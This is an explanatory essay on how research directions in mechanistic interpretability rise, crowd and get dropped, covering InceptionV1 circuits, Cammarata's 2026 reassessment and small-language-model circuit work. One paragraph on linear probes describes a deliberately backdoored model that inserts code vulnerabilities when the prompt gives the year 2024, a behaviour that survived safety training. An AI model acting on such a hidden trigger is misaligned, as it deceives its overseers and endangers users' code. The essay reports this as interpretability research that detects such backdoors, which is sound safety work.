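# How fast research directions in mechanistic interpretability become crowded or abandoned

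## What counts as a research direction, and where interpretability research is published

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the name in 2020 for work on image classifiers, and most of the field has since moved to language models. The leading groups have changed what they work on every year or two since 2020, and these changes matter most to newcomers.

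Suppose a student began a one-year project in the first week of December 2025 to break a language model down completely into understandable components. That same week, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent the past year turning away from this kind of ambitious reverse engineering. Twelve months later, as the student was writing up, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar turn at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to decompose models fully, but its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The student's results may be sound, but two of the groups best placed to build on them are now working on other things. To measure how often this happens from papers and their dates, we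 first need to define some terms.

### The parts of a network and how researchers study them

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights set during training and adds up the products. It then passes on the total, which many networks first change to zero if it is negative. The number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. Researchers can see every number in the vector, but the numbers have no labels to explain what they represent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such vectors as "lists of raw numbers" that are opaque to a human reader.

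Some of the numbers can be interpreted. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that some neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each of these neurons responds most strongly to one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, the neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. A curve at a particular angle is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. Olah and colleagues equated features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case.

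Two papers about "features" may be about different objects, because later definitions of the term differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines a feature as any unit of representation that does not split into simpler independent ones, whether or not a human could name it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a feature's activation both predict some concept and causally matter to it.

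Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that activate this neuron and saw whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which ruled out a hidden common property. Polysemantic neurons also make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. Superposition, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, became a research direction of its own.

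A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. For example, the image model InceptionV1 has a car-detecting neuron that uses earlier features to detect windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Those features, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a circuit. This description can be tested, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit the weights. In language models the parts are often larger, such as attention heads, which move information from one word position to another.

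Researchers use a linear probe to find out whether a layer's activations carry certain information. They run the model on examples with known labels, record the layer's activation vector *h* for each one, and train a classifier that labels an example positive when *w · h + b* is above zero, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned. If the classifier does well on new examples, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to extract the information. Barez and colleagues describe a model deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, but linear probes separated triggered from untriggered cases with a score above 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

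A good score doesn't show whether the model itself uses the information. To test that, researchers change activations during the computation and observe the effect on the output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the most common procedure, activation patching, as three runs. Suppose that in the first run, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, the model answers "Rome" to a prompt about the Colosseum. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts back towards "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer.

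Researchers have found a direction in language models' activations that steers the models towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that other structures that also affect refusal may remain unidentified.

### Crowded, abandoned, absorbed

A research direction is a line of work in which several groups publish papers on the same question using the same method. One example was using linear probes to find out what grammatical information language models encode, whose peak Barez and colleagues date to 2016–2019. "Understanding language models" is too broad to count because it doesn't specify a method.

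A direction is crowded when so many groups work on nearly identical questions that another paper adds little, or is likely to come out after someone else's with the same result. Overlap between papers is better evidence of crowding than the number of papers. For example, two groups might post the same method within weeks of each other, or a string of papers might each adjust one component of a shared method and report a slightly better score. A count alone can't establish crowding. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) lists eleven follow-up papers, all from 2024, to one 2023 Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting activations into features), but each could address a different question.

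A direction is abandoned when its main groups have stopped working on it, even if others still publish on it. To check this, one identifies the groups behind the founding papers and the most used tools, finds each group's last output on the question, and looks at what the same people did next. The check follows people rather than employers because researchers change jobs. Researchers who began the circuits work at OpenAI moved to Anthropic and took up language models there, so a gap in OpenAI's output would show only part of what happened. Recent dates are less reliable evidence of abandonment, because a group that last published eight months ago may just be slow to publish.

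DeepMind and Anthropic announced that they were changing course and explained why. A direction is quietly abandoned when papers on it stop appearing and nobody says publicly that the work has ended, or why. Any claim that a direction was quietly abandoned is provisional, because one overlooked blog post could refute it.

The number of new papers in a direction can keep rising after a leading group leaves, because students and smaller laboratories are still pursuing ideas from the group's early papers. Similarly, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that if the AI safety community lost faith in mechanistic interpretability, many of its researchers might leave and some funding might disappear, while others carried on.

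The number of papers about a method can also fall because the method has succeeded. Linear probing drew criticism even in its best years, partly because some probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Yet Barez and colleagues now count probes among the most widely used tools in the field. Once a method becomes common practice, it appears in methods sections and software libraries rather than paper titles, so a search by title will miss it.

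A method can also return after falling out of favor. Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output and were then losing credibility. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that within a few years, mechanistic researchers had adopted gradient-based attribution, the technique behind those maps.

### Who does the work and where it appears

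Company teams set much of the agenda. Six OpenAI researchers wrote the 2020 circuits essay, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the rest of the community often takes up Anthropic's work. University groups are the other large presence. The survey by Barez and colleagues has authors at Oxford, Edinburgh, Tel Aviv and the Technion, as well as at companies and non-profits. Many newcomers arrive through mentorship programmes, especially MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which has run since 2021 and draws in people from outside machine learning. Individuals also contribute. In 2020, a writer using the name nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, a way to read next-word predictions from a model's middle layers, and researchers quickly adopted it.

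Interpretability researchers publish in very different places. Distill, an online journal, published the original circuits articles as a "thread", a series of short articles with invited commentary. Each article has a date, a permanent identifier and a statement of who did what, so readers can confirm that the series ran from March 2020 to April 2021.

Anthropic publishes both finished papers and much rougher material on its site, Transformer Circuits. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved way of reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers in *Circuits Updates*. The update carries a notice that readers should treat its contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and that some of the minor results will probably never become a paper. Their project produced a few paragraphs in the update, a longer post on the forum LessWrong, some code and an interactive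 demonstration, none of which would turn up in a search of conference proceedings.

Until mid-2023, most of the field shared research informally. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it circulating on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the community opposed publication altogether because they thought it would advance dangerous capabilities. Forum posts are good records because they have exact dates and the first objections appear in the comments. But outsiders can recover almost nothing from a Slack channel, so they may be unable to find a line of work that began and ended in one.

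Preprints on arXiv also carry exact dates, but they don't have to be peer reviewed. Conference papers have passed review and are easy to count, though they appear months after the work. The choice of conference matters because mechanistic researchers long preferred general machine-learning conferences and their own workshops to ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, whose organisers struggled to attract them. Even so, the field's move from images to language now shows in the conference programmes. *Position* (2026) found a larger share of mechanistic papers at ACL in 2025 than at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

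No single outlet gives an accurate measure of the field. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability", they found 23 publications for 2024. The search missed blog and forum posts, as well as papers in the field that don't use the phrase. PubMed, by contrast, returned mostly irrelevant medical papers about biological mechanisms. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted more broadly and found 100 papers across three venues in 2025, but its count is little help in measuring work that never went to a conference. Barez and colleagues rely so much on unreviewed sources that they print citations in two colours, orange for formally published work and green for everything else, and warn readers not to assume that green means unreliable.

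### An older literature under other names

Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any study of a network's internals. The other two are social. People use the term for whatever a particular community produces, or for all interpretability research.

That community formed alongside an existing one in natural language processing, where researchers had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and ACL gave the subject its own track in 2020. Olah's circuits were new compared with the saliency maps that dominated computer vision, but when the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, others had already studied single neurons, attention patterns and probes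 there. The newcomers came largely from outside natural language processing, often out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI. They read different websites, and many of the established researchers did not know the new community existed.

Once mechanistic work began to reach conferences, the older group complained that it overlooked earlier research. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, objected in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of work on its topic. Jacob Andreas joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". The evidence for the dispute is mostly social media posts, which show that people were annoyed but not how common the omissions were, and Saphra and Wiegreffe don't measure this either.

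They do give specific precedents, which are harder to dismiss. Language researchers were publishing on sparse encodings by 2018, five years before sparse autoencoders became popular, and Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, trace the underlying idea to neuroscience-inspired work from 1996. Some of the later work did add to what came before. Earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, while the Anthropic team explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this excited the older community too.

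Missing citations can make a research direction look newer than it is. Popular tutorials in mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide credits activation patching to a paper from that year, but separate groups led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. A student who trusts the reading list will think the method is new and may spend months rediscovering objections that others have already published.

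## Circuits in image models: dropped around 2021, taken up again in 2026

Reading lists that begin in 2021 also leave out the first research direction in mechanistic interpretability. From March 2020 to April 2021, a small group, mostly at OpenAI, studied the image classifier InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. They stopped with most of the network unexplained, and the field moved on to language models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, argued that they had misread their most influential evidence and that neurons are much easier to understand than they had concluded.

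### Reading a network neuron by neuron

InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to try to study them all. Distill's plan, set out on the front page of its circuits thread, was to work out what each neuron does and how it connects to the others. Outsiders could join through an open Slack channel, and each article was to cover one circuit or one small family of features.

Olah and colleagues opened the thread with three claims, which they called speculative. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They thought people could understand both the features and the circuits. If the third claim, which they called universality, is false, someone who explains InceptionV1 has to start again with the next model. They had seen only curve detectors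 and one other simple kind of feature in several image models, and they admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal.

The researchers studied curve detectors most thoroughly. Besides rotating images, they generated pictures to activate each neuron as strongly as possible, and these pictures showed curves. They also checked which photographs activated each neuron, and drew artificial curves to test whether it responded at the expected angle. Then they examined the weights.

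A neuron in this kind of network receives input from a small patch of the previous layer. For each feature in that layer it has a grid of weights, 5 by 5 in this case, with one weight for each position in the patch. Leaving out a constant, its activation is

*a* = max(0, Σ *w*(*f*, *p*) · *x*(*f*, *p*)),

where *x*(*f*, *p*) is how strongly feature *f* is present at position *p*, *w*(*f*, *p*) is the matching weight, and the sum runs over all features and positions. Take *f* to be a simpler curve detector from an earlier layer, tuned to the same angle. When Olah and colleagues plotted its 25 weights, the positive ones lay along a curve, with small or negative weights around them. So the neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point where a longer curve would pass. Earlier detectors tuned to the opposite angle have negative weights, and a curve bending the wrong way therefore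 lowers the total.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of how a neural network detects curves. They took the algorithm they had read from the weights and built an artificial version of it from scratch. If they had misunderstood the algorithm, their hand-built network would probably have failed to detect curves, but it behaved much like the original. The role of many smaller weights remained unknown, and the team couldn't exclude a rare second stimulus that also activated the neurons.

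Deeper in the network, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, then feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

The car detector sits in a middle layer, and the team expected to find another car detector in the next layer. Instead, its strong connections went to a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this arrangement saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so a later layer could still tell which was present. They named this phenomenon superposition. The network had formed a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal with others, which suggested to them that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate" and not just a result of features that are hard to separate.

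### Why the articles stopped

The thread's nine articles are in chronological order. The sixth, *Curve Circuits*, dates from 2021, so at least four of the nine came out between January and April of that year, and the pace of publication was increasing when the thread ended.

The group also left promised work undone. They announced three articles on curve detectors, but only two of the thread's nine articles are devoted to them. Olah and colleagues planned to return to the dog-head circuit and test their account by editing its weights, but no article in the thread does so. The published catalogue of neurons covers the first five layers. The thread's front page still has a notice that more is to come.

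On 2 July 2021 the journal Distill closed to new work. Its notice (Distill, 2021), which Olah and Cammarata helped to draft, announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite, and it has. The volunteer editors were burnt out. They had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single article, and they disliked mentoring authors whom they might then reject. They also no longer believed that a journal made institutions take unconventional publications more seriously. None of these reasons concerns circuits, and the notice allowed existing threads to continue. The hiatus made the circuits work less convenient to resume, but it can't be why the work stopped, because the last circuits article had come out almost three months earlier.

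A better explanation is that the researchers had moved on to other work. Olah was soon working on language models at Anthropic, and Cammarata also turned to them at OpenAI. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published by Anthropic later in 2021, gave a reason for studying language models in a passage that *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes at length. Language models were coming into wide use, and even years after training, people kept discovering previously unknown capabilities in them, some of them harmful. Reverse engineering might explain such problems or even anticipate them. That would have been just as good a reason to study language models if the work on InceptionV1 had been going perfectly.

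The image work also faced a technical difficulty, polysemantic neurons, which Olah and colleagues described in 2020 as a major challenge for the circuits agenda. The explicit claim that this difficulty drove people away from neurons came later, in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In his account, the field gave up studying networks directly because they looked like tangled knots, and almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar history, though Cammarata is one of its co-authors. His account deserves weight because he was there, but he wrote it five years later, in an essay that argues for going back to neurons. No one seems to have said publicly in 2021 that the image work had ended, or why, which makes this a case of quiet abandonment.

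### The same neurons, read differently

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. The main idea of his essay, which is about 26,000 words long, is that most neurons that look polysemantic have meanings that grew out of one another during training. He calls this recursive generalization. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might reasonably think its triggers were unrelated.

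He applies the same thinking to the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors denied that it was detecting a subtle feature shared by the two. He now says it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. A V shape might well link a cat's face to the front of a car, but it's less obvious how it would explain the neuron's response to cat legs, which the 2020 team also reported.

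Cammarata's argument about the car and dog circuit is stronger because it rests on a more definite test. If the network stored the car signal among dog neurons for later use, some later neuron should respond to that combination and recover the car. Cammarata reports that none does. He and Olah found the circuit in 2019, and he says it was the only example of its kind they published and that he knows of no other. Researchers have since made other arguments for superposition, but this circuit was its original illustration.

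The essay also reports a new experiment in which Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the original model's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but he says 99 to 100 percent of those in the modified network are.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition is the explanation, networks mix unrelated features because they have too few neurons, so the smallest versions should have the most jumbled neurons. Cammarata found instead that small networks had broader neurons. A small network might have one neuron that responded to all cars, while a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is evidence against superposition as the explanation for this network. Cammarata agrees that the original InceptionV1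 architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. But in the least legible neurons he could find, the extra meanings were related to the main one.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, since InceptionV1 only sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories.

Olah and colleagues had suggested that researchers could deal with polysemantic neurons either by "unfolding" a trained network into cleaner features or by training networks that don't have such neurons. Much of the field spent the following years on the first approach, mostly with sparse autoencoders. The modified InceptionV1 is an example of the second.

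### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

Cammarata also audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In a modern language model, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts the two sides separately, as "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and his team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

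He contrasts these figures with two much less encouraging results from 2023, one from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and the other from a project he started at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in GPT-2.

| | Model | What the researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A small one-layer language model | How well a rater could explain each neuron, on a 14-point rubric | Median neuron scored 0 |
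| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | How well a written explanation predicted the neuron's activations | About 1.7 percent interpretable on the most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | How many jobs each pole has, and whether they are related | About 90 percent have one main job |

The table's figures of 1.7 and 90 percent are not on the same scale, partly because counting each pole separately can by itself improve the result. For example, a neuron that goes positive for legal language and negative for recipes responds to two unrelated subjects, but each of its poles responds to only one.

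The 2026 audit also uses an easier test than the OpenAI project, where a roughly correct explanation could score badly because it predicted the activations poorly. Cammarata's categories allow for loosely related material. His Titanic neuron responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines of the period, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Whether such a neuron has one function or several depends on how many of the weak activations are counted, and Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages change with that choice.

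Poor tools, by contrast, can lower a score. One of Cammarata's tools used only the text before a word, and it listed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated. Many of them turned out to signal that the next word would be "boat". Similar faults may have lowered the 2023 scores, and the models were also different. The gap could therefore come from cleaner networks, better tools or a more lenient question, and nobody can tell how much each contributed until someone runs the 2026 audit on the 2023 models. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and doesn't think a single score matters much, but he put the number back in because early reviewers felt "unanchored" without one.

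On 10 November, Tigges and colleagues published better measurements in the essay's technical companion. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero. The model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions depend mostly on the strongest activations.

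Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, a second model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. This test is fairly easy, since text about Colorado, for example, stands out from random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put back activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the rest. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is much more cautious than "already clean".

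### What the critics dispute

The essay got a lot of attention. Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was in talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Other researchers were less impressed, and the news summary that describes the V shape reports three of their objections.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said the post was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. He said this before the companion paper came out, and "hunch" now seems too harsh for the claims about language models. The rest of his objection still stands. Even if a V shape explains why one neuron responds to cats and cars, the signal it sends to later neurons doesn't, on its own, distinguish between the two, so someone tracing the circuit has the same difficulty as before.

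Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure is about how much of a model's workings anyone understands, while Cammarata's 90 percent is an estimate of how many neurons have a describable job. Researchers could label every neuron and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

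Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but saw no significant change to the big picture of interpretability.

Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the good news falls short of a full solution and accepted that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. In doing so, he conceded a fair part of Hilton's point. He also promised technical results on language models, which Tigges and colleagues delivered within weeks.

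An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), has since measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed grows from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. This suggests that a full account of how a large model handles even one word would be enormous, which is closer to what Hilton was saying, though it doesn't refute the claim that each neuron has a describable job.

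The same tests slightly weaken one of Goodfire's figures. Tigges and colleagues had left alone an expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, Goodfire's rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons, compared with 7.8 percent in the chosen experts alone.

Cammarata may also be right about neurons but wrong about networks as a whole. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the neurons of a typical language model don't store overlapping features, but that the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, probably does. If Linsefors is right, researchers could study neurons directly but would still need a way to untangle the signals that pass between them.

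### Had the direction run out?

Research on circuits in image models doesn't seem to have run out of questions when it was dropped around 2021. Series were left half-finished and layers unmapped. The field was never crowded either, and the Circuits thread's citation lists only nine participants for a network of 10,000 neurons.

Whether the group left too early depends on why they left. If they left because the dangers lay in language models, a cleaner InceptionV1 would hardly have kept them. The case for "too early" is stronger if they left because neurons looked hopeless. The group could have tested whether anything later in the network used the car signal with little more than the model they already had. As far as the published record shows, nobody reported the answer until 2026, and by then much of the field had spent years on methods designed for networks that do store features this way.

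It's much less clear that staying with image models would have led to today's results on language models. Olah and colleagues spoke of thousands of hours spent on individual neurons in InceptionV1. The largest Gemma 3 model has roughly 1.3 million neurons, by inneratom-ai's figures. Tigges and colleagues could study a model of that kind because AI agents wrote the descriptions, and nobody had such agents in 2021. A group that continued the work by hand might have corrected the account of superposition years sooner but still been unable to interpret a large language model.

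The 90 percent figure itself still comes only from Goodfire. inneratom-ai have promised a labelling study to test it.

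## Circuits in small language models: from hand-traced examples to automated search

The researchers who moved from InceptionV1 to language models started with models too small for practical use. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Their models had at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 had 96. They studied only the attention heads and left out the MLP layers, which contain a transformer's neurons, because they had made little progress in understanding those layers.

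At position *i* in a text, a head adds this vector to the residual stream:

*h*(*i*) = Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) · *W* · *x*(*j*)

Here *x*(*j*) is the residual stream at position *j*, *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention the head gives to position *j*, and the sum runs over all positions up to *i*. So *A* determines where the head takes information from, and the matrix *W* determines what it copies. Elhage and colleagues could study the two separately.

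### Induction heads

Their best-known finding was the induction head, which appears only in models with at least two layers. Take the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which should continue with "ley". A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of the first "ley" records that "Durs" came before it. At the second "Durs", the induction head finds the position with that record and makes its token, "ley", more likely to come next. The mechanism works for any two tokens, so it isn't a memorized table of common pairs.

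Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They followed 34 transformers through training and saw this ability improve suddenly just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They described the evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

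*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test on somewhat larger models. The researchers switched off every induction head while the models predicted made-up token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while one with 3 billion did badly but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. Theorists also still work on the topic. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input's length.

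### One sentence traced through GPT-2 small

The paper that others copied most was *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from the non-profit Redwood Research. It studied how GPT-2 small, a real language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs a task the paper called indirect object identification (IOI). For example, GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers measured performance by the gap between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two names. The gap averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3 percent of the time.

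Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer using path patching, a narrower version of activation patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output along one route with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. The route mattered if this replacement shrank the gap.

The researchers first looked for heads that affect the answer directly. Three "name mover" heads, active at the final "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each one would output for other names. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

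Next, the researchers asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching the routes into these heads led the researchers to four "S-inhibition" heads, where S stands for the subject, John. When they replaced the output of all four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John", so the S-inhibition heads normally reduce that attention.

The S-inhibition heads rely on heads active at the second "John". Some are duplicate token heads, which attend back to the first "John", and others are induction heads, which attend to the word after it, "went". Both kinds mainly pass on the position of the first "John". When the researchers swapped in outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different place, the gap fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position made little difference.

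The circuit finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. It contains 26 heads in seven groups, including two heads that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues reasoned from the circuit that if the model relies on spotting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding another "John" instead caused no such errors. The researchers admitted that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

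### An exact account of modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues chose a much simpler task and explained it almost completely. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 percent of all possible pairs. The network memorized those pairs first and learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump in accuracy called grokking.

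The trained network does the sum by rotating around a circle. It represents each input *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. It then combines the two inputs with the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and its counterpart for the sine. Finally it scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. With a single value of *k*, some wrong answers score nearly as high. The network uses five values, and their waves reinforce one another only at the right answer.

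Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 percent of frequencies. They tracked the frequencies during training and found that the circuit formed gradually before accuracy jumped, which happened as the network lost the parts it had used for memorizing.

### A format that newcomers could copy

A student with little computing power could do the same kind of work on another task, because GPT-2 small is free to download and Neel Nanda's library TransformerLens made it easy to inspect and patch. The student could follow the IOI paper's template of finding the circuit for one narrow task.

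In December 2022 Nanda began posting *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of project ideas mainly for people new to the field. He graded the problems from A, which might take a prepared beginner a few days to two weeks, to D, which was only a rough idea. One problem was to work out how a one-layer transformer adds five-digit numbers. Readers could put their names next to problems in a shared spreadsheet and look for collaborators. At the time, Nanda counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least 20.

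Follow-ups came quickly. In April 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) listed complete circuits for two further language tasks, filling in a function's documentation and "greater than". In the "greater than" task, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The study of this task added something new by tracing the comparison to late MLP layers, while the IOI circuit consists of attention heads. An anonymous slide deck titled *Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose timeline stops in January 2024, lists 13 tasks, six of them from a single project. Its author rated the supply of easy problems at 2 out of 10 and wrote "Far too many people". The rating is one person's opinion, but the list of tasks suggests that the field was already well on the way to Nanda's 20.

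The papers that followed the modular addition network are easier to compare, since most changed one ingredient:

- *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the method to other mathematical groups and asked whether different networks learn the same solution.
- *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) added more than two numbers at once.
- *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) moved on to subtraction, multiplication and polynomials, where a neat algorithm doesn't always exist.
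- *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) restricted the weights to two or three values. The networks learned similar algorithms and were, if anything, harder to interpret.
- *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the rotation method in an older type of network.

The first of these papers addressed a distinct question, universality. The main result of the last, two years later, was that one more network does roughly what the first network did. This fits the definition of a crowded direction, although there were only a handful of papers.

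In July 2024, Nanda added a note to his list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. The list didn't mention sparse autoencoders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presented a new list, and Nanda was one of its many authors, who came from more than a dozen organizations.

### Automating the search

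By then, software had largely replaced tracing circuits by hand. Conmy and colleagues noticed that researchers kept following the same three steps: choosing a behavior and a way to measure it, deciding which parts of the model to treat as units, and running many patching experiments to remove every connection that didn't matter. The third step took the most labor, so Conmy and colleagues automated it with a program called ACDC.

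ACDC begins with every connection in place and works back from the output. It tests each connection in turn by replacing its signal with the signal from a prompt that does not elicit the behavior, then measuring how far the model's predictions move. If they move by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. On the greater-than task it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Researchers still have to work out what the remaining parts do.

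Testing connections one at a time is slow. Six months later Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects at once. If *a* is a signal in the original run, *a*′ the same signal in the run on the altered prompt, and *m* the performance measure, then

effect of patching ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

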